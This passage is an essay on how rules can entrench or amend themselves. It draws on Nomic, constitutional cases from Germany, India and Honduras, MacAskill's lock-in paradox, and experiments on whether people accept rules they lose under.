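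H. L. A. Hart had answered an earlier version of the argument in *Self-Referring Laws* (1964). The two clauses would conflict only if both applied at once, but Article 88 governs amendments until the Danes replace it, and the new clause governs them afterwards. Similarly, a club can decide by a show of hands to use secret ballots from next year without contradicting itself.

In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), the philosopher Peter Suber accepted that self-amendment is contradictory if each new rule must follow logically from an old one. He saw this as a reason to give up that view of law. In his view, rules are valid because citizens and officials accept them, and people can accept a change that can't be deduced from the old rules.

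Hart's answer seems enough to remove the contradiction. Suber's is more useful for understanding where the new rule gets its authority, since people sometimes accept self-amendments that look odd. In 2006, Florida's voters raised the share of the vote needed for future constitutional amendments from a simple majority to 60 per cent. The change took effect even though just under 58 per cent voted for it, too few to pass it under the new rule.

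### Nomic

Florida's voters made their constitution harder to amend, but people can use the same method to remove protection. Suber invented Nomic, a game in which players can watch this happen. On each turn, a player proposes a change to the rules and then throws a die for points. The game became widely known in 1982 through Douglas Hofstadter's column in *Scientific American*.

The game starts with just under 30 rules, some immutable and some mutable. If two of them conflict, the immutable rule wins. Players can change an immutable rule, but they must first vote unanimously to make it mutable. Changes to mutable rules also need unanimity at first, but after two rounds a simple majority is enough unless the players have decided otherwise. An immutable rule lets any player quit at any time.

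Suppose Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dev have reached the third round, and everyone except Dev wants to stop players from quitting.

1. Ada proposes making the rule on quitting mutable. Dev votes no, so the proposal fails, and Ada loses 10 points.
2. Ben proposes making a different rule mutable, the one that demands unanimity for this kind of step. He says it will liven up the game, and all four agree.
3. Cleo proposes amending that rule so that a simple majority is enough. She wins by three votes to one.
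4. Dev sees what is coming and proposes restoring unanimity. He loses by three to one, and loses 10 points.
5. Ada again proposes making the rule on quitting mutable, and wins by three to one.
6. Ben proposes amending it to say that nobody may quit, and wins by three to one.

Every step was legal. Dev gained 30 points from his three defeats, because Nomic gives 10 points to anyone who votes against a change that passes, but the points hardly make up for losing. His mistake was to guard the rule he cared about and not the rule that protected it. Similarly, if a society needs unanimity to replace its voting rule but a majority can change that requirement, the majority could remove the requirement and then replace the voting rule.

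Real legislatures have left this gap open. In New Zealand, changing the voting age and a few other election rules requires the votes of three quarters of Parliament's members, or a referendum. The section that imposes this requirement doesn't protect itself, so a bare majority could repeal it and then change the voting age. Members of Parliament have kept to the requirement anyway. This supports Suber's view that such rules depend heavily on people's acceptance, and suggests the islanders should worry about habits as well as wording.

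Nomic's rules bind only people who keep playing, so Dev can always escape them by quitting. An islander who loses her right to leave can't escape the island's rules that way.

### Unamendable clauses in Germany, India and Honduras

Constitutional clauses that nobody may amend have become common. In *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017), the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai found them in fewer than a fifth of the national constitutions adopted before 1945, but in more than half of those adopted between 1989 and 2013.

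The best-known limit on constitutional amendment is Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, which its drafters wrote in 1949 with the events of 1933 in mind. Two thirds of both houses can amend most of the Basic Law, but they may not change the principles in Article 1, on human dignity, or Article 20, on democracy, the rule of law and the federal and social state. They also may not abolish the division of the country into states or the states' part in making federal laws.

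The Federal Constitutional Court has read the clause narrowly. In 1970 it upheld, by five votes to three, an amendment that let the state tap telephones secretly and replaced review by courts with review by bodies that parliament appointed. The dissenters thought the amendment violated the principles that Article 79(3) protects. In 2004 the court upheld an amendment that allowed the police to bug homes, but struck down much of the statute implementing it. In its first seven decades, the court struck down no amendments under the clause. It is hard to know whether the clause deterred bad amendments or mattered little, because German politics never again came close to 1933.

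India's constitution has no such clause. In 1973, in *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala*, the Supreme Court held by seven votes to six that Parliament may amend any part of the constitution but may not destroy its "basic structure". The court has used this doctrine several times. In 1975, when Indira Gandhi was ruling under a state of emergency, Parliament amended the constitution to put the prime minister's election beyond the reach of the courts. The court struck down that provision, and in 1980 it struck down another amendment that had declared Parliament's power to amend unlimited.

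Those decisions look like good examples of protection against capture. A 2015 decision is harder to defend. Judges had controlled the appointment of senior judges since the 1990s. Parliament voted almost unanimously to give that task to a commission, and more than half the states ratified the change. The court struck it down four to one, holding that judicial independence is part of the basic structure. The judges may have been right to fear political appointments, but they were also ruling on their own power, and no amendment could overrule them.

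In Honduras, the constitution of 1982 limited presidents to one term, made the limit unamendable, and removed from office any official who proposed changing it. In 2009, soldiers flew President Manuel Zelaya out of the country after he tried to hold a poll on calling an assembly to write a new constitution. In 2015, the Supreme Court declared the limit inapplicable, and Juan Orlando Hernández, then president, won a second term in 2017. The ban on changing the limit therefore contributed to a crisis when people obeyed it, and did not protect the limit once the judges stopped obeying it. The ban was also bad because it punished people for making an argument, as does a norm of shaming anyone who questions existing norms.

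An unamendable clause gives final authority to whoever interprets it. German and Indian judges at least have to publish reasons and answer dissents. The islanders have no judges, so if they make "hear the other side" unamendable, the farmers and foresters will argue about what it means. A narrow clause that both sides can apply, such as "no vote may abolish the annual meeting", would suit them better than a broad one about dignity or basic structure.

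### How long constitutions last

Thomas Jefferson thought no constitution should outlive the people who made it. In 1789 he wrote to James Madison that every constitution "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". He took the number from mortality tables, which suggested that half the adults alive at any time would be dead about 19 years later. Madison replied that a government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that the approach of each deadline would unsettle everyone who had relied on the old laws.

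Real constitutions last about as long as Jefferson wanted. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied the national constitutions written since 1789 in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), and estimated that half last no more than 19 years. They found that constitutions tend to last longer if the drafters involved many groups, if the text is detailed, and if it is fairly easy to amend. They argue that ease of amendment helps because people who cannot amend a constitution will eventually replace it.

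This is some evidence against strict entrenchment, but calm politics may explain both why some countries amend their constitutions peacefully and why those constitutions last. A constitution that lasts may also still be unjust.

Researchers also disagree about whether formal amendment rules have much effect. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Ginsburg and Melton found that the formal rules were a poor guide to how often a country amends its constitution, and that its past habits were a better one. In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2022), the political scientist George Tsebelis replied that earlier measures of difficulty were flawed. He measured difficulty by which institutions must agree to an amendment and by what majorities, and found that countries with more demanding rules do amend less. Countries with easy rules vary a great deal, since an easy procedure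 allows amendments but doesn't give anyone a reason to want them. This variation fits the earlier finding about habits, so the two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest.

In 2016, Tsebelis and Dominic Nardi reported that among the mostly rich countries of the OECD, those with longer constitutions amend them more often, and also tend to be poorer and more corrupt. They suspected that long constitutions contain more clauses that large majorities later want to remove. This is in tension with the finding that detail helps a constitution survive, although a constitution can survive because people keep amending it.

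None of these studies is about moral principles, and people don't overthrow an ethic in a coup. But they can stop taking a principle seriously if it no longer fits their lives and they have no accepted way to revise it. If the islanders could never revise "hear both communities" to include the newcomers, they would probably come to ignore the whole principle.

### The lock-in paradox

The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that openness to revision may depend on entrenching some things. He fears value lock-in, a point at which the values that guide society stop changing. A group with advanced AI might take over and fix its own values, since software does not age and can be copied perfectly. Competition could also cause lock-in if the culture with the strongest army suppressed the rest. Leaving everything open would not prevent either outcome. MacAskill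 argued that people must therefore lock in some institutions and ideas "to prevent a more thorough-going lock-in of values", which he called the lock-in paradox. His candidates include free speech and international limits on how dominant one country may become.

The islanders face a small version of this problem, because if they can adopt any rule by majority vote, they can abolish voting. Suber guarded against this in Nomic with an immutable rule that changing the rules must never become completely impossible.

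The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), objects that attempts to prevent value lock-in could cause it. A central power strong enough to limit competition between nations, or to make everyone pause and reflect, would also be strong enough to lock in its own values. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under competition. He also doubts that long life makes values stable, since cities, firms and nations can outlive their members and still change what they value.

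Hanson's objection is serious, but it applies more to entrenched rules that create a new danger, such as one setting up a powerful regulator, than to rules that mostly remove a danger, such as a ban on cancelling elections. MacAskill's later remarks lean towards spreading power out. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, Wiblin (2026) reports that MacAskill would prefer a coalition of democracies to build superintelligent AI rather than any single country, because one democracy might well turn authoritarian but several are unlikely to do so together.

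Goldstein and Salib think the danger depends mainly on whether one institution can come to dominate all others, and that elections, separated powers and individual rights already work against this. They would rather adapt these institutions than design new ones. But if AI systems could vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could create the most voters, so they suggest entrenching limits on creating AI voters that ordinary majorities could not change.

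Schliesser (2023) makes a different complaint in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, that MacAskill presumes to act as humanity's partial legislator without the consent of the living or the unborn. MacAskill wants to promote open-minded and exploratory values, but many people are not open-minded and do not wish to be. Schliesser thinks that a theory which takes moral disagreement seriously has to tolerate them too. Edda, for example, regards the question of the sacred land as closed. An upper tier can accommodate her if it stops her from closing the question for others but does not require her to keep an open mind. A defender should admit that it cannot accommodate everything she wants.

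### How short commitments become long ones

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays about the long-term future, MacAskill (2025) describes how a little entrenchment can grow. A world government that will very probably hold power for 10 years could use that time to make another 20 years likely, then use those 20 to make another 40 likely, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

A regime's chance of keeping power in the long run depends heavily on whether its risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10 per cent in every period, the regime has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods and zero chance of surviving forever. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, to 5, then 2.5, and so on, the regime's chance of never losing power is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81 per cent. In general, a regime has some chance of lasting forever if its risks shrink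 fast enough that their sum is finite.

MacAskill applies the same thought to norms. The world might at first commit only to some minimal moral rules, and these could harden into something much more thorough. This possibility is uncomfortable for anyone who proposes a short upper tier because they believe it leaves everything else open.

One of MacAskill's remedies is to make commitments explicitly temporary. Major new laws and institutions would lapse after, say, 20 years unless people renewed them. His model is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought these into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill admits that people may put a great deal into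 competing for influence as each renewal approaches.

Expiry has a worse drawback for an upper tier. If a rule lapses unless people renew it, its absence becomes the disagreement point in talks about renewal. Suppose "hear both communities" expires after 20 years unless they both agree to keep it. The farmers, who can win votes without it, could demand 20 plots in return for agreeing. Expiry seems better suited to details, such as notice periods, than to principles that protect the weaker side. The islanders could review such principles on a fixed date and keep them in force unless they agree on a change. New York does something similar by asking its voters every 20 years whether to call a constitutional convention.

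In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) argues that society should aim for *viatopia*, a state from which it can steer towards a very good future without yet knowing what that future is. His provisional list of what this requires includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible, letting better arguments win over time, and having enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. The stability requirement raises the lock-in paradox again. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai points out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Entrenching a way of picking out the better arguments would take a side in that dispute, which a society could avoid by entrenching only the freedom to argue.

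Short commitments can also usefully lead to longer ones. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that the country leading in AI might pause its development for one month. Its leaders could then extend the pause a month at a time for as long as seems useful. A global convention could likewise spend a month writing a constitution that lasts for a year. One month is far easier to agree on than a century, and people would know more when deciding on each extension than they do now.

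This works by the same mechanism as escape velocity, as Forethought acknowledges. Rulers also extend emergency powers this way, a few months at a time, with a good reason each time. The two cases should differ in who can refuse the extension. If the people who benefit from a temporary measure also decide whether to renew it, they can make it permanent.

Wiblin summarises MacAskill's view by comparing it to the American convention of 1787, which he says locked in a process of deliberation and not a particular outcome. This is only partly true, because the convention also protected the slave trade for 20 years and gave every state an equal vote in the Senate, which no state can lose without its consent. It wrote both protections into the article that sets out how to amend the Constitution. People who design a process usually have interests in its results, so a two-tier theorist should check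 whether the amendment rules protect particular goods.

### Stronger evidence for deeper changes

Beren Millidge's proposal, which includes the six constraints for advanced AI, sets a higher standard for revision when a change is deeper or harder to undo. Millidge distinguishes habits of acting well, habits of revising those habits, and habits of revising the methods of revision. People can change a shallow policy quickly and on modest evidence, because they can change it back. They should need much more evidence to change how they gather evidence or judge mistakes, because an error there will distort later decisions. The levels could continue indefinitely, but Millidge suspects that only the first few matter much.

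A simple model shows why the standard should rise. Let *q* be the islanders' credence that a change is an improvement, *G* the total gain if it is, and *L* the total loss if it is not. The change is worth making if *qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*, or *q* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). Suppose a good change brings a gain of 1 a year for 50 years, so *G* is 50.

| Change | Loss if it is a mistake | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|
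| Cut the notice for meetings from seven days to three, and reverse this after two years if it fails | 2 | 4% |
| Burn the records of past hearings to save the cost of keeping them | 50 | 50% |
| Abolish the annual meeting, so that later mistakes also go uncorrected | 450 | 90% |

The losses are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact figures. A change that is easy to reverse may be worth trying even if it will probably fail, but a change that prevents later correction requires near certainty.

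The islanders cannot apply the model directly, because the farmers will report whatever credence gets them the result they want. The islanders therefore need procedures that stand in for strong evidence, and Millidge suggests several. People should make the smallest change that fixes the problem and record why they made it, what they rejected and what it left unsolved. Those affected should be able to contest the change, and no body should certify its own powers. The means of contesting a principle must also work in practice, since a right of appeal that nobody can use leaves the principle as fixed as a formal ban on revising it would.

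Even with a graded standard, the gradual drift that Millidge fears from thin principles could happen to the hearing itself. Suppose the islanders regard a 10 per cent cut in speaking time as minor and make 20 such cuts over a century. A two-hour hearing would shrink to about 15 minutes, although no single cut needed much evidence. They could guard against this by comparing each new version with the original as well as with the last one, which requires good records. Millidge imagines future civilisations going further and consulting preserved minds from earlier periods. But people who see that their values have drifted may not want to reverse the change, because they may prefer the values they have now.

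It is less clear whether the upper tier itself is open to change. Millidge wants people to reject any change that would destroy the core they are trying to preserve, but also wants them to have a procedure for contesting and changing even the highest principles. These aims are compatible if the only fixed part is people's ability to contest the principles. The islanders could then make one narrow clause unamendable. Unlike the Honduran clause, it would protect its own critics, because it would forbid any change that prevents people from proposing further changes or punishes them for doing so.

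A large majority in each community could be allowed to amend the remaining principles, in two votes a few years apart. That would let the islanders extend the hearing to the newcomers, though slowly. A change that took away somebody's vote, hearing or right to leave could also need the consent of those who would lose it. This follows the American rule about the Senate, but it should protect only claims that everyone has equally. If it also protected privileges, Maud's relatives could use it to keep power in the founding families forever.

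### A fifth irrevocable directive

In 1993 the Parliament of the World's Religions called its four directives irrevocable. In 2018 it added a fifth, a commitment to a culture of sustainability and care for the Earth. The addition did not contradict the original declaration, since all four directives remained in place. The declaration had mentioned the natural world from the start, partly under the directive on respect for life, so the fifth directive gave more prominence to an existing concern.

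"Irrevocable" evidently meant that directives could be added but not removed. Similarly, Millidge's ban on shrinking the moral circle lets people extend protection to new beings but not withdraw it. One-way rules like these are attractive because they let later generations correct the founders' omissions while keeping what the founders got right.

Allowing additions more easily than removals does not help correct what the founders got wrong, and it makes mistakes in later additions hard to remove too. Adding a principle can also weaken an old one without changing its wording. When the islanders must choose between feeding the hungry and sparing the last ancient plots, a separate directive about the Earth gives the trees a stronger claim than they had as part of another directive, so the claim of the hungry becomes relatively weaker. If the islanders do make additions easier, they should ask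 whether they would accept each new principle knowing that their grandchildren could never remove it.

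## Evidence on whether people keep to rules under which they lose

A rule protects the foresters only if the farmers keep to it when it means losing land, however firmly the islanders entrench it. Some researchers have let groups choose a rule before anyone knew whom it would favour, and others have compared rules chosen by vote with imposed ones. Others have studied communities that share a forest or a fishery, or asked people whether they accepted a decision that went against them.

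### Rules that people choose before they know their place

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, put the question to groups of five students in 98 experiments at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. In most of them, the group discussed four principles for distributing income and tried to agree on one:

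1. Make the lowest income as high as possible, as Rawls's difference principle requires.
2. Make the average income as high as possible, as Harsanyi recommended.
3. Make the average as high as possible after guaranteeing everyone a minimum, which the group sets.
4. Make the average as high as possible while keeping the gap between richest and poorest within a limit, which the group sets.

In the basic version, the students first practised alone, drawing an income class at random and receiving a dollar for every $10,000 of income. The group then chose a principle for another draw with higher stakes. If its members could not agree unanimously by secret ballot, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

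Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about three in four chose the guaranteed minimum, ten chose the highest average, and only one chose the difference principle. One student wanted to be rich but added, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry." Seven other groups failed to agree, all in Warsaw, where the experimenters had ended discussion after five minutes by mistake. The pattern was similar in all four places, although the Polish groups set a much higher minimum, about $19,700 on average compared with $10,300 to $11,300 in North America.

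Later experiments also found little support for the difference principle. About 14 per cent of subjects acted on it in a 2010 study by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, and 9 per cent in a 2005 study by Stefan Traub and colleagues.

People find it harder to live under a rule than to choose it. In 28 of their experiments, Frohlich and Oppenheimer had the students earn money over three rounds by correcting spelling mistakes in passages from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, then taxed the higher earners to bring the others up to a guaranteed minimum. Among 105 students who worked under this rule, 68 ranked it first before they started and 66 did so at the end. Those who paid the tax were as satisfied with the rule after three rounds as before.

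Students who agreed with their group's rule raised their output from 5.4 corrections in the first round to 6.9 in the last, while the output of those who had preferred a different principle fell from 5.2 to 5.0. The dissenters had no real chance to break the rule, but they seem to have put less effort into working under it. Since nobody assigned the students to agree or disagree, other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

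A more direct test comes from five Google DeepMind studies with 2,508 participants, which Laura Weidinger and colleagues published in 2023. Participants chose the principle an AI assistant would follow in helping a group. PsyPost describes a version in which each member harvested one of four fields, some much poorer than others, and the assistant could either help the worst-off or maximise the total harvest. People who chose before learning their own position favoured helping the worst-off more often than people who already knew it. They were also more likely to stand by their choice in a later round, when they knew their position and had a selfish reason to change. The preference for the worst-off does not contradict the earlier results, because these participants could not choose a guaranteed minimum.

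Other evidence on veils of ignorance is mixed. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) lists seven studies in which people made more generous choices before they knew their role, but notes that other studies found mixed effects or none.

All these experiments concern a good that everyone wanted. A student who doesn't know her income class still knows she wants more money, but an islander who doesn't know whether she is a farmer or a forester doesn't know what she wants the land for. The Swiss university UniDistance describes an experiment by Michael Kurschilgen which suggests that this difference matters. Participants who were prompted to state their moral views behind a veil of ignorance became less selfish, but their judgements of fairness moved further apart because each person followed her own ideal more closely. A veil may therefore be better at reducing selfishness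 than at reducing disagreement about what is good.

### Voted rules and imposed rules

People might keep to a rule more readily if they had a vote on it. This is hard to test, because groups that vote for a rule contain more people who like it and would have followed it anyway. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, separated the effect of voting from the effect of already liking the rule.

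They had 276 students at Brown University play a Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of four, with a new random partner from the group each round. After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperating partner. The table shows a player's earnings in points, and 50 points were worth a dollar.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 50 | 10 |
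| **Player defects** | 60, or 48 with the fine | 40 |

Without the fine, defecting always pays better. With it, cooperating pays better only if the partner's probability of cooperating is above 30/32, or about 94 per cent, so a player who cooperated still risked earning less than by defecting.

The computer then counted the votes in some groups. In the others it ignored the votes and decided at random whether to impose the fine. It told the students whether their group's votes had been counted, and they played ten more rounds.

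In the first of these rounds, 72 per cent of students cooperated in groups that had voted for the fine, and 50 per cent in groups where the computer had imposed it. But 55 of the 72 students in the first set of groups had themselves voted for the fine, compared with only 33 of the 64 in the second. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore compared students who had voted the same way.

| | Group voted for the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
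|---|---|---|
| Students who had voted for it | 82% cooperated | 58% cooperated |
| Students who had voted against it | 41% cooperated | 42% cooperated |

Voting made a large difference to the supporters, but Dal Bó and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of the effect to supporters learning from a successful vote that others were on their side. In extra sessions with 148 students, the computer imposed the fine and told some groups that at least two members had voted for it. Only 62.5 per cent of the supporters in those groups cooperated.

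The opponents of the fine matter more for a two-tier theory, because they lost the vote. At first, they cooperated no more when the fine was chosen by vote than when it was imposed. From the third to the sixth round after the vote, they cooperated about 30 percentage points more than opponents under an imposed fine, partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated. The effect then faded. These figures are rough, because only 17 opponents were in groups that voted for the fine. They suggest that voting on a rule leads the losers to follow it, if at all, mostly through the winners' example.

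It is also unclear how widely the effect holds. *The Democracy Effect* confirms it in the 2010 data with a different statistical method, but reports no such effect in an experiment where people worked at a task and their pay did not depend on others' effort. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students also worked at a task, but taxes and transfers linked their incomes. Students who received transfers raised their output from 3.7 corrections to 5.4 if their group had chosen its rule, and went from 3.2 to 3.1 if the experimenters had imposed it. Perhaps voting matters most when each person's reward depends on what the others do. A truce over land is such a case, since a farmer who leaves the forest alone relies on the foresters to leave her fields alone. But Dal Bó and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to a whole state or nation.

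More recent experiments have looked at how groups choose rules. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let groups pick their own voting rule and report results consistent with Buchanan and Tullock's model. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) adapts Frohlich and Oppenheimer's design to AI agents, so it is poor evidence about how people behave when they lose.

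### Communities that share a resource

Communities that share a forest, a fishery or an irrigation system have more at stake than students in a laboratory. Economists once expected such communities to ruin what they shared unless a government or a private owner took over. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described many that had managed well for generations, and identified eight design principles that they tended to have in common:

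1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people benefit in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check on the resource and its users, and answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
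7. Outside governments let the users make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, small organisations sit within larger ones.

The third principle is the closest to "hear both communities". Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, looked for evidence on all eight principles in 91 studies. They rated each study's support for the principles from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.7. They also coded 77 individual cases for whether the community had managed its resource successfully and which principles it followed. Of these, 49 had enough information on the third principle.

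| | Managed successfully | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Users could help change the rules | 20 | 7 |
| Users could not | 6 | 16 |

Of the communities with a say in their rules, 74 per cent succeeded, compared with 27 per cent of those without. The correlation was 0.47, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between success and having monitors who answered to the users was higher, at 0.79. Of the 28 communities with such monitors, 27 succeeded, compared with two of the ten without them. Even communities that write their own rules evidently need someone to check that people follow them.

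These figures do not show that a say in the rules causes success. A community whose members already trust one another may find it easier both to let everyone take part and to protect its forest. Cox and colleagues also had to rely on what the original researchers reported, and they left many cases blank. Some critics they cite accept the third principle but warn that powerful local people can take over the meetings, leaving users with only a formal say. "Success" here means that the resource and the arrangement lasted, which could happen in a village where the same families lost every argument.

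Later research has filled some of these gaps. Jacopo Baggio and colleagues (2016) examined combinations of the principles in 69 cases and found that benefits in proportion to contributions and rules suited to local conditions mattered for every kind of resource, while the importance of other principles varied. To test causation, Tara Slough and colleagues (2021) ran randomised trials in six countries, introducing community monitoring in 400 communities and comparing them with 347 others. Monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource, even though outsiders had started it. Nobody seems to have run a trial on that scale for the right to change the rules.

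Some of these communities also limit how much anyone can lose. In the Taos Valley in New Mexico, irrigation associations normally share water according to how much land each member owns. In a drought, they change the rule so that every member has enough to survive. Irrigators in Peru have done much the same. Such a drought rule resembles the guaranteed minimum that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose, and may help explain why members with little land put up with a rule that usually favours those with more.

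### Fair treatment and favourable outcomes

The psychologist Tom Tyler has argued that people care so much about fair treatment that it can lead them to accept decisions that go against them. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed 1,575 residents of Chicago and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who thought the police and courts had treated them fairly were more likely to regard them as legitimate, and those who did reported obeying the law more. Legitimacy mattered more than whether people expected to be caught.

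If Tyler is right, people could keep to the rule "hear the other side" with little enforcement, since the hearing would reconcile losers to the result. But his survey measured how fair people *thought* a procedure was, and they may have thought it fair because they liked the result. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, tested this in 28 experiments in Sweden. In each, they varied the procedure, recorded whether people got the decision they wanted, and then asked them how fair the procedure was and how willing they were to accept the decision.

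The largest experiment used a national sample of 1,001 adults. They imagined that their municipality had decided whether to ban begging, either by a referendum or by a vote of the elected council. On a scale from 0 to 1, getting the decision they preferred raised acceptance by 0.42. Holding a referendum instead of a council vote raised it by 0.02, which could easily be chance.

The procedure had so little effect on acceptance because it raised perceived fairness only slightly, and perceived fairness only partly translated into acceptance. A referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.12, and moving from the lowest to the highest perceived fairness was associated with 0.47 more acceptance. Multiplied together, these give an effect of about 0.06, more than half of which was cancelled by a small effect in the opposite direction. Winning raised perceived fairness by 0.26, about twice as much as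 the referendum did. Tyler's link between perceived fairness and acceptance is therefore real, but authorities have only limited control over how fair people think a procedure is.

Nine of the experiments involved real decisions. The researchers gave each school class about $290 to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration. In one experiment, with 118 pupils, an expert made the decision either after hearing the pupils discuss it or without any discussion. This is close to a direct test of "hear the other side". The discussion raised perceived fairness by 0.17 but acceptance by less than 0.02, while getting the preferred decision raised acceptance by 0.18. In another experiment, the researchers sometimes rigged a vote by making the class vote again, to favour the losing side. Acceptance was 0.14 higher when they did not, which is over half the effect of winning in that experiment.

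Esaiasson and colleagues conclude that a decent democratic government has little to gain from improving its procedures if it wants losers to accept a particular policy. This seems right for the procedures they studied, but they compared the largest possible difference in outcomes, winning and losing, with fairly small differences in procedure. Most Swedes would probably consider both a referendum and a council vote legitimate. The result with the rigged vote suggests that losers do notice serious unfairness. Nobody in these experiments lost their vote or their right to speak altogether. The experiments measured reactions to single decisions, and the researchers allow that fair procedures may build trust in authorities over many years.

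It would help if losers believed they had been heard. In a survey experiment and a case study of how politicians respond to citizens, Esaiasson and his co-authors found that people reward politicians more for listening and explaining than for following majority opinion. But this depends on people believing that the politicians paid attention, and those who had lost were reluctant to believe it. The foresters may likewise conclude from the result alone that their hearing was a sham.

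### Goods that people hold deeply

Most of this evidence comes from people with little to lose. The students in Dal Bó's experiment earned about $25 for half an hour, and a Swedish pupil who lost the vote missed a party, but a forester could lose the place where her parents are buried. The experiments were also short, whereas the foresters might lose every year for decades and stop expecting to win next time.

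The few studies that look at important issues are mostly discouraging. In survey experiments in Switzerland and the United States, Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist (2008) found that giving the public a voice made no difference to people's reactions when the issue was important to them. The psychologist Linda Skitka has argued that people with a strong moral conviction about an outcome care little about the procedure that produced it. Jaime Napier and Tyler replied in 2008 that fair procedures still affect such people's willingness to accept a decision. Both views may be partly right, since a procedure can matter to people with strong convictions and still matter much less than the outcome.

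Skitka and two colleagues later surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court ruled in 2006 on a state law that allowed doctors to help terminally ill patients die. People with stronger moral convictions about the issue trusted the court less and were less willing to accept its decision, but the opposite was true of people with stronger religious convictions about it. So deep commitment to a good does not always make people reject a procedure. Edda's belief that the land is sacred might lead her to defy the assembly, or it might include a duty to respect lawful authority. The other islanders cannot tell which from the strength of her belief.

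Refusing to accept a decision is also different from breaking the rules. Someone who tells a researcher that she rejects a ban may still obey it while campaigning for its repeal, and the upper tier requires no more than that. The experiments on acceptance did not record whether losers broke any rules, so they probably underestimate how often losers keep to them. The laboratory games may overestimate it, because cooperating in them cost at most a few dollars.
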